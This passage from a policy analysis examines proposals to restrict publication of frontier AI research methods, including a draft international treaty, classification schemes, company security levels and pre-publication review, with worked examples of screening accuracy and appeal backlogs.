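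Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect protecting methods to conflict with productivity more than protecting model weights does. A company can keep weights on a few secure servers, but methods also exist in conversations, documents and people's heads. Protecting them means dividing up knowledge so that fewer people see the whole. The researchers base this judgement on discussions with experts and a review of earlier work. They did not measure the output of laboratories at different levels, so nobody can use their framework to estimate how much a particular rule would reduce research output.

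### Commercial secrecy in AI laboratories

AI companies already keep much of their research secret for commercial reasons. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on its GPT-4 model, for example, omitted the model's size, training method and data, citing both competition and safety. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a leaked method could wipe out an advantage that took years and billions of dollars to build.

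The effect of any government rule on publication is hard to measure because laboratories also withhold findings for safety and competitive reasons. Suppose a laboratory usually publishes 20 findings a year. A new secrecy law deters it from publishing five of them, and in the same year its managers hold back another five because a competitor is catching up. Outsiders see publications fall from 20 to 10 and cannot tell how much of the drop the law caused. Even the laboratory may not know, since its managers can consider legal risk, safety and competition in the same meeting.

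The law might also affect the 80 findings that the laboratory never meant to publish. Today an engineer may discuss some of them with colleagues in another office, or take general know-how to a new job. A secrecy law could stop both without changing the publication record. Researchers would need evidence from inside companies to detect this.

University groups and developers that release their models openly would be easier to study because they normally publish. But comparing their publications before and after a rule could mislead, because a group worried about a rule on cyberattacks might describe the same experiments as work on defence.

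### How far the older evidence carries over

The patent studies apply best to AI researchers who would otherwise publish. If a university group discovered the same training method as the private laboratory and a secrecy rule kept the group from publishing, other groups could not build on the method, much as inventors could not under secrecy orders. If a laboratory always intended to keep its training memo private, a ban on publication would cause almost no further loss of this kind. The figure of about 40% is therefore not a reliable forecast for AI research as a whole.

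AI methods also become outdated much faster than most inventions in the patent studies. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given language-model performance about every eight months. At that rate, the computing power needed would fall to less than a twentieth in three years. A three-year secrecy order could outlast the usefulness of the method it protected. It could also do more harm than in a slower field by blocking several rounds of improvement. Which effect would be larger depends on how quickly other researchers would discover the method independently, which neither patent study measured.

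The finding that contractors suffered less probably applies to AI too. A large AI company with cleared staff and government customers could get permission to share restricted work, while a start-up or university group might learn only that the subject was off limits. Smaller firms were also the most likely to leave their fields after the wartime orders. A content rule could therefore strengthen the leading companies even if officials applied it equally to everyone.

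The pathogen study is more useful for rules about model weights. A law that let only registered laboratories hold dangerous weights would resemble the pathogen rules because it would restrict possession but not the publication of findings. Researchers might then produce as many papers as before but spend more on each. The comparison is imperfect because a pathogen laboratory guards a physical sample, whereas anyone who obtains a weights file can copy it.

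None of these studies can show whether the lost research would have been good for the world. A count of missing papers or citations would not distinguish research that improves attacks from research that improves defences. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, want governments to build the capacity to halt dangerous AI development, so they might regard slower progress on more powerful models as a benefit. But a rule that kept the attack report secret could also slow the people who would use it to repair vulnerable networks.

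## Proposals for a content rule on AI research

Congress has not made AI methods a restricted subject, but since August 2025 several authors have proposed rules or security measures that would limit who can learn them. The proposals differ in what they cover, who decides, and what happens to someone who finds a restricted method without government help.

### The draft treaty and other proposals

The most detailed text is a draft treaty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want a coalition led by the United States and China to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until developers can do so safely. The draft caps the computing power that developers may use to train a model. Better methods would weaken that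 cap, so Article VIII also restricts four kinds of research:

- methods for training general-purpose AI that would "significantly" increase its capabilities towards superintelligence or "dramatically" reduce the computing power it needs
- methods for training models across scattered sites outside monitored facilities, or for evading the cap
- advances in making AI chips or their components
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

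Research on a particular application, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, remains free if it does not advance general cognitive capabilities.

A Research Controls division, with a representative from each member country, would sort restricted research into controlled work, which governments monitor, and prohibited work, which they must prevent. Governments could not fund, host, teach or publish prohibited research. Under Article IX, each country would penalise violations and set up a secure system for reporting and containing restricted discoveries made by accident. An independent researcher who stumbled on a prohibited method would have to keep it secret and stop working on it. Born secrecy is milder in this respect. In the 1960s, private companies could continue their centrifuge research even though the Atomic Energy Commission regarded the results as Restricted Data.

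The classification scheme that Mark and Scher examine would apply only to the United States and would need a new law. Anyone who published AI research that an agency had classified would face consequences similar to those for publishing other classified information. Mark and Scher use the scheme as an example for legal analysis, without specifically endorsing it, and list no restricted subjects. They also leave unclear whether research would be secret by default. They write that agencies decide what to classify, which suggests that private authors may publish until an official acts, but also that researchers release their findings once the government has declassified them, which suggests that the work is secret from the start.

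*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) starts from the draft treaty and lists 28 ways to check or encourage compliance, but leaves open which research to prohibit. One of the 28 is pre-publication review. Organisations and researchers that seem relatively likely to do prohibited work, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, would register research plans with the treaty's inspectors before starting and submit results to them before publishing. The inspectors might use automated classifiers to speed up both checks. A student not designated as high-risk could publish without review, but the ban would still apply to the student's work.

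The measures proposed in the RAND study of algorithmic insights need no new law, because each company decides what to protect. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cover new techniques for training a model, improving it after training or running it more efficiently, and exclude general knowledge that is already public. At the second of their five security levels, a company shares sensitive research only with teams that need it. At the third, it divides the research into formal compartments, with a separate confidentiality agreement for each. At the fourth, it also reviews what employees publish, and at the fifth, it limits some methods to people with security clearances or equivalent vetting. These duties apply to the company's own people, so an outsider who discovers the same method independently can publish it.

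In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, Arnold (2025) proposes sorting AI models into three tiers by risk. Arnold, a political scientist, has written about the harms of excessive government secrecy, but he thinks openness cannot protect AI laboratories from Chinese espionage. He would leave low-risk models largely unregulated. In the middle tier, the state would enforce secrecy for some weights and new algorithms. In the top tier, a new classification system would treat both the models and the methods for building them as state secrets.

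| Proposal | Subject covered | Who decides | What happens to a private author's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, Article VIII | Methods for more capable or cheaper general-purpose AI; ways to evade monitoring; AI chips | An international division with a representative from each member country | Government monitors it if controlled; author must stop if prohibited |
| Mark and Scher | AI research that agencies choose to classify; no list | US agencies, with authority from Congress | Author cannot publish while it is classified |
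| Scher | Left open | Treaty inspectors, perhaps with automated classifiers | Designated authors submit results before publication |
| Brass-Gershovich and colleagues | New AI techniques that a company considers sensitive | The company | No effect on outsiders; employees follow company rules |
| Arnold | High-risk models and the methods for building them; some middle-tier assets | A White House task force would help set the tiers | State secrecy would apply; no procedure for authors |

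Article VIII applies most clearly to the training memo among the laboratory's four items. The treaty deals with new models mainly by limiting training. The attack report and the weapon transcript describe what a model can do, so they would not be restricted research unless they also revealed a better training method. Mark and Scher's scheme could cover any of the four if Congress defined AI research broadly enough.

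### Defining the restricted subject

The Atomic Energy Act names physical weapons and materials. People dispute exactly what it covers, but a physicist can usually tell whether a paper is about producing plutonium. Plutonium and enriched uranium are also hard to obtain, so someone who learns a weapon's design still cannot easily build it. Mark and Scher acknowledge that the physical barriers to developing AI are much lower.

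The two hardware categories in Article VIII resemble the nuclear definition because they refer to chips. But some of the processes that make AI chips also make smartphone chips, so a ban on better AI chip fabrication could affect companies that have nothing to do with superintelligence.

The category for training methods is harder to apply because it depends on a method's future effects. The method in the training memo would halve the cost of a model, about the reduction that eight months of ordinary progress would bring if the saving is all in computing power. Officials could disagree about whether that reduction is dramatic or routine. Scher concedes in his 2026 paper that predicting the later effects of research is inherently difficult, which is a serious problem for a rule that requires authors to register their plans in advance.

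The exemption for applications has the same weakness. In 2017 Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind most current language models, in a paper mainly about machine translation. An official reading it then could reasonably have treated it as work on a specific application, so the exemption might have covered one of the methods the treaty is meant to stop. According to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the transformer cut the computing needed for a given result about sevenfold, equivalent to nearly two years of average progress.

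Arnold's tiers have a related problem because they would depend on a model's abilities, such as strategic planning and autonomous decision-making, while a training method can be used in many models. The same technique can improve a harmless translation system and a dangerous autonomous one, and its discoverer may have tested it only on a small model.

At the 1975 Asilomar conference, scientists agreed on a narrower rule for genetic research. Their voluntary guidelines ruled out certain experiments, including cloning DNA from highly dangerous organisms, and researchers could check a planned experiment against that list. An AI rule could likewise name particular techniques, but it would cover only those already recognised as dangerous.

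Article VIII would address this problem by letting the Research Controls division answer researchers' questions and revise the definitions, which would help an author near the boundary. But the division includes a representative from each member country, and it would also receive the reports of accidental discoveries. An American who asked whether the training memo was restricted might therefore have to describe it to Chinese officials, and a Chinese researcher might likewise have to describe work to American officials. This arrangement makes sense if the aim is to keep everyone from using the method, but it would defeat Arnold's aim of keeping the method from a rival country.

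### How long a secret might last

Secrecy gains little time if another group soon finds the same method. For example, in 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, devised a way to exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. GCHQ kept it secret for 24 years, until 1997, but Leonard Adleman and two colleagues in the United States had found essentially the same method by 1977, so the secrecy was useful for only about four years.

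AI methods may spread faster. OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 without publishing its training method in detail. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model and described how it was trained. DeepSeek's discovery was only partly independent, because outsiders could see that OpenAI's approach worked. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues class the idea of a reasoning model as easy for outsiders to notice and copy, whereas a subtle training trick may leave no visible trace. They expect some methods to give an advantage for only weeks and others for years.

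The gap between closed models and those with openly released weights gives a rough idea of the typical delay before others learn a method. In June 2026 Scher described the knowledge available from the open-source community as "perhaps several months behind the frontier". In their 2025 draft, Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Neither figure measures how long an individual method stays secret. An open developer may already know a method but lack the chips to use it, in which case the method stays secret for less time than the gap suggests. Open developers also learn from papers that a secrecy rule would suppress, so such a rule might widen the gap.

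A delay of about six months would be shorter than ordinary US rulemaking. Mark and Scher allow up to 90 days for the White House budget office to review a proposed rule, 30 to 60 days for public comment, and up to 90 more for a final review. These steps could take up to 240 days, not counting the time needed to draft the rule and answer comments. If an agency had to amend its definition for each new method, open developers might have the method before the amendment took effect. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt the agency from much of this process. An agency could also classify individual papers under a broad definition, but authors would then have less warning about what the definition covers.

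A worldwide ban could make secrets last longer because fewer people would be looking for them. Scher expects that criminal penalties, stigma and lost investment would reduce work on frontier AI to about 1–10% of its previous level, though he calls the estimate speculative. If discoveries slowed in proportion, a method that now takes six months to rediscover would take five years at 10% of current effort. A national rule would not have this effect, because foreign researchers would continue as before.

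Even the worldwide figure may be too optimistic, because those who continued the research would probably include well-funded secret government projects with excellent staff. Scher also expects AI systems to do much of the research by the time a treaty takes effect. Many copies of one system could then search for the same method, and a secret project would need chips but few human experts.

### Scarce chips and the value of delay

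Supporters of secrecy can reply that frontier training, like a nuclear weapon, depends on something scarce. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced processor chips, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced machines for printing them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a stolen training recipe is useful only to someone with enough computing power, data and engineering talent, although a thief who lacks these could sell the recipe to someone who has them.

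Finding a method often takes much less computing power than using it at full scale. According to an analysis that Scher cites, developers could have found about half of the innovations behind the AI models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing capacity than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no way to detect every group of chips that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and testing them at scale takes far more chips.

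This suggests that knowledge of which ideas work at scale may stay secret longest. Many groups might think of the technique in the training memo, but only a few could afford to confirm that it halves the cost of a frontier model. A rule could therefore cover results only from experiments that use more than a set amount of computing power. Researchers would know in advance whether they were near the threshold, and few university groups would reach it. The threshold would need regular revision as methods improved. The rule would also miss cheap techniques for improving a finished model, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think small teams could use to make publicly available models more capable.

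Secrecy about methods can also keep limits on chips effective for longer. The draft treaty would bar anyone from keeping more computing power outside monitored facilities than 16 H100 chips provide. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in mid-2025 and would take about two years to reach the treaty's training cap of 10²⁴ computing operations. If methods kept improving at the average rate that Scher and colleagues cite, about threefold a year, the same chips could train an equally capable model in about 81 days after two years of progress. Scher and colleagues would restrict research largely for this reason. Keeping a method secret mainly delays competitors when chips are not limited, but when they are, it also keeps small, hidden groups of chips from becoming dangerous.

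A short delay may be worthwhile if someone can use the time. Six months could let software companies fix the flaws that a new model can exploit, but it would help much less with a problem that needs decades of research. Scher and colleagues think a halt may have to last that long.

### Screening 20,000 papers

Pre-publication review also has to find a few dangerous papers among many harmless ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that authors submit 20,000 papers a year, 20 of them dangerous, and that reviewers judge 95% of each kind correctly. They would flag 19 dangerous papers and 999 harmless ones, so fewer than 2% of the flagged papers would be dangerous.

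If the rule is narrowed to experiments above a set amount of computing power, it covers 1,000 papers, including 18 of the 20 dangerous ones. With the same accuracy, reviewers flag about 17 dangerous papers and 49 harmless ones, so about a quarter of the flagged papers are dangerous. Three dangerous papers go unflagged, two because they fall outside the definition and one because reviewers misjudge it.

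A second review of each flagged paper could have a similar effect. The figures in the table hold if the second reviewers are also right 95% of the time and make their mistakes independently of the first reviewers.

| Rule | Papers reviewed | Dangerous papers stopped | Harmless papers stopped | Dangerous papers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad definition | 20,000 | 19 | 999 | 1 |
| Narrow definition | 1,000 | 17 | 49 | 3 |
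| Broad definition with a second review | 20,000 | 18 | 50 | 2 |

The second review looks almost as good as the narrow definition, but every author still has to submit and wait. At two hours per paper, the first round alone would take 40,000 hours and require about 20 full-time reviewers, compared with one under the narrow definition. Real reviewers would also tend to repeat each other's mistakes, because a harmless paper that confuses one specialist may confuse the next.

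The narrow definition works in this example because it covers most of the dangerous papers. If it covered only 10 of them, reviewers would miss at least half, however carefully they read. Whether one missed paper matters more than hundreds of suppressed ones depends on how much harm the missed paper could do and how soon someone else would publish the same result.

Officials who fear blame for a disclosure would probably flag more papers than the example assumes. If they flagged 20% of the harmless papers and caught all 20 dangerous ones, they would stop 2,997 more harmless papers than in the example and catch one more dangerous paper. Automated classifiers would save time, but with the same error rates they would produce as many false alarms.

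### Safety research under a content rule

Some research makes AI systems both safer and more capable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite this as a method that greatly improves both a language model's usefulness and its alignment, or how well its behaviour matches what people intend. If someone invented the method while the draft treaty was in force, officials could treat it as a restricted improvement in training. Article VIII exempts specialised applications but has no separate exemption for safety research.

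This is a particular problem for the treaty because Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions after alignment researchers had a record of success over several years. If the ban also stopped useful alignment methods, the restrictions could last longer. Scher and colleagues could answer that researchers could still study existing models and, with approval, train medium-sized ones. That would be enough for much safety work, but inspectors would allow only approved methods in those training runs, so a new alignment technique might need special permission.

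A rule that covered evaluation results would slow repairs and keep outside researchers from checking whether the laboratory's safeguards work. Officials could share the technical details with selected companies and publish a summary, as US nuclear officials did when they gave Anthropic warning signs it could use without a clearance. But outsiders could not check the summary against the evidence.

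### Reviewers, expiry dates and appeals

Reviewers with security clearances could let some safety research continue under a secrecy rule. They could read restricted findings, repeat tests and tell the government when a restriction was blocking important work. But few people have the necessary skills. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to frontier development. Many qualified reviewers would therefore be judging research by a competitor of their current or recent employer.

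A central review office would also collect methods from many companies in one place, defeating the purpose of the companies' internal compartments and making the office an attractive target for spies. As a partial solution for checking companies' code, Scher suggests an automated system that reports to inspectors only whether the work breaks the rules. A first check of papers could work the same way, but an author who disputed the result would eventually need a person to read the paper.

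An expiry date would suit a national rule meant to preserve a lead. Officials could restrict a method for six months and renew the restriction only with evidence that competitors had not found the method. They could also lift the restriction as soon as someone else published the method. The rules for Restricted Data include neither limit. Expiry fits the draft treaty less well. A method that makes dangerous models cheap to train remains dangerous after several groups discover it, so the treaty's supporters would have reason to renew the restriction indefinitely.

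Authors would also need a way to challenge a decision. Mark and Scher explain that when the government takes away a protected interest, courts generally expect notice, a hearing and an impartial decision-maker. Courts decide how much procedure is due by weighing the importance of the interest, the risk of error and the burden on the government. The risk of error would be high under the broad definition, since about 98% of the flagged papers were harmless. Articles VIII and IX let researchers ask the Research Controls division to clarify or change the rules, but do not give them a hearing or set a deadline for the division to answer. Better procedure would not by itself overcome the First Amendment's presumption against prior restraints.

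An appeals body would need far more capacity than the current classification appeals panel, which decided 14 public appeals in fiscal 2024. At that pace, appeals over all 999 wrongly flagged papers would take about 71 years, and even the 49 under the narrow definition would take three and a half. The deadlines that De Mooy proposes for model reviews would keep such a backlog from amounting to a ban. Officials might then refuse difficult papers just before the deadline, so someone outside the reviewing office would need to examine their reasons.
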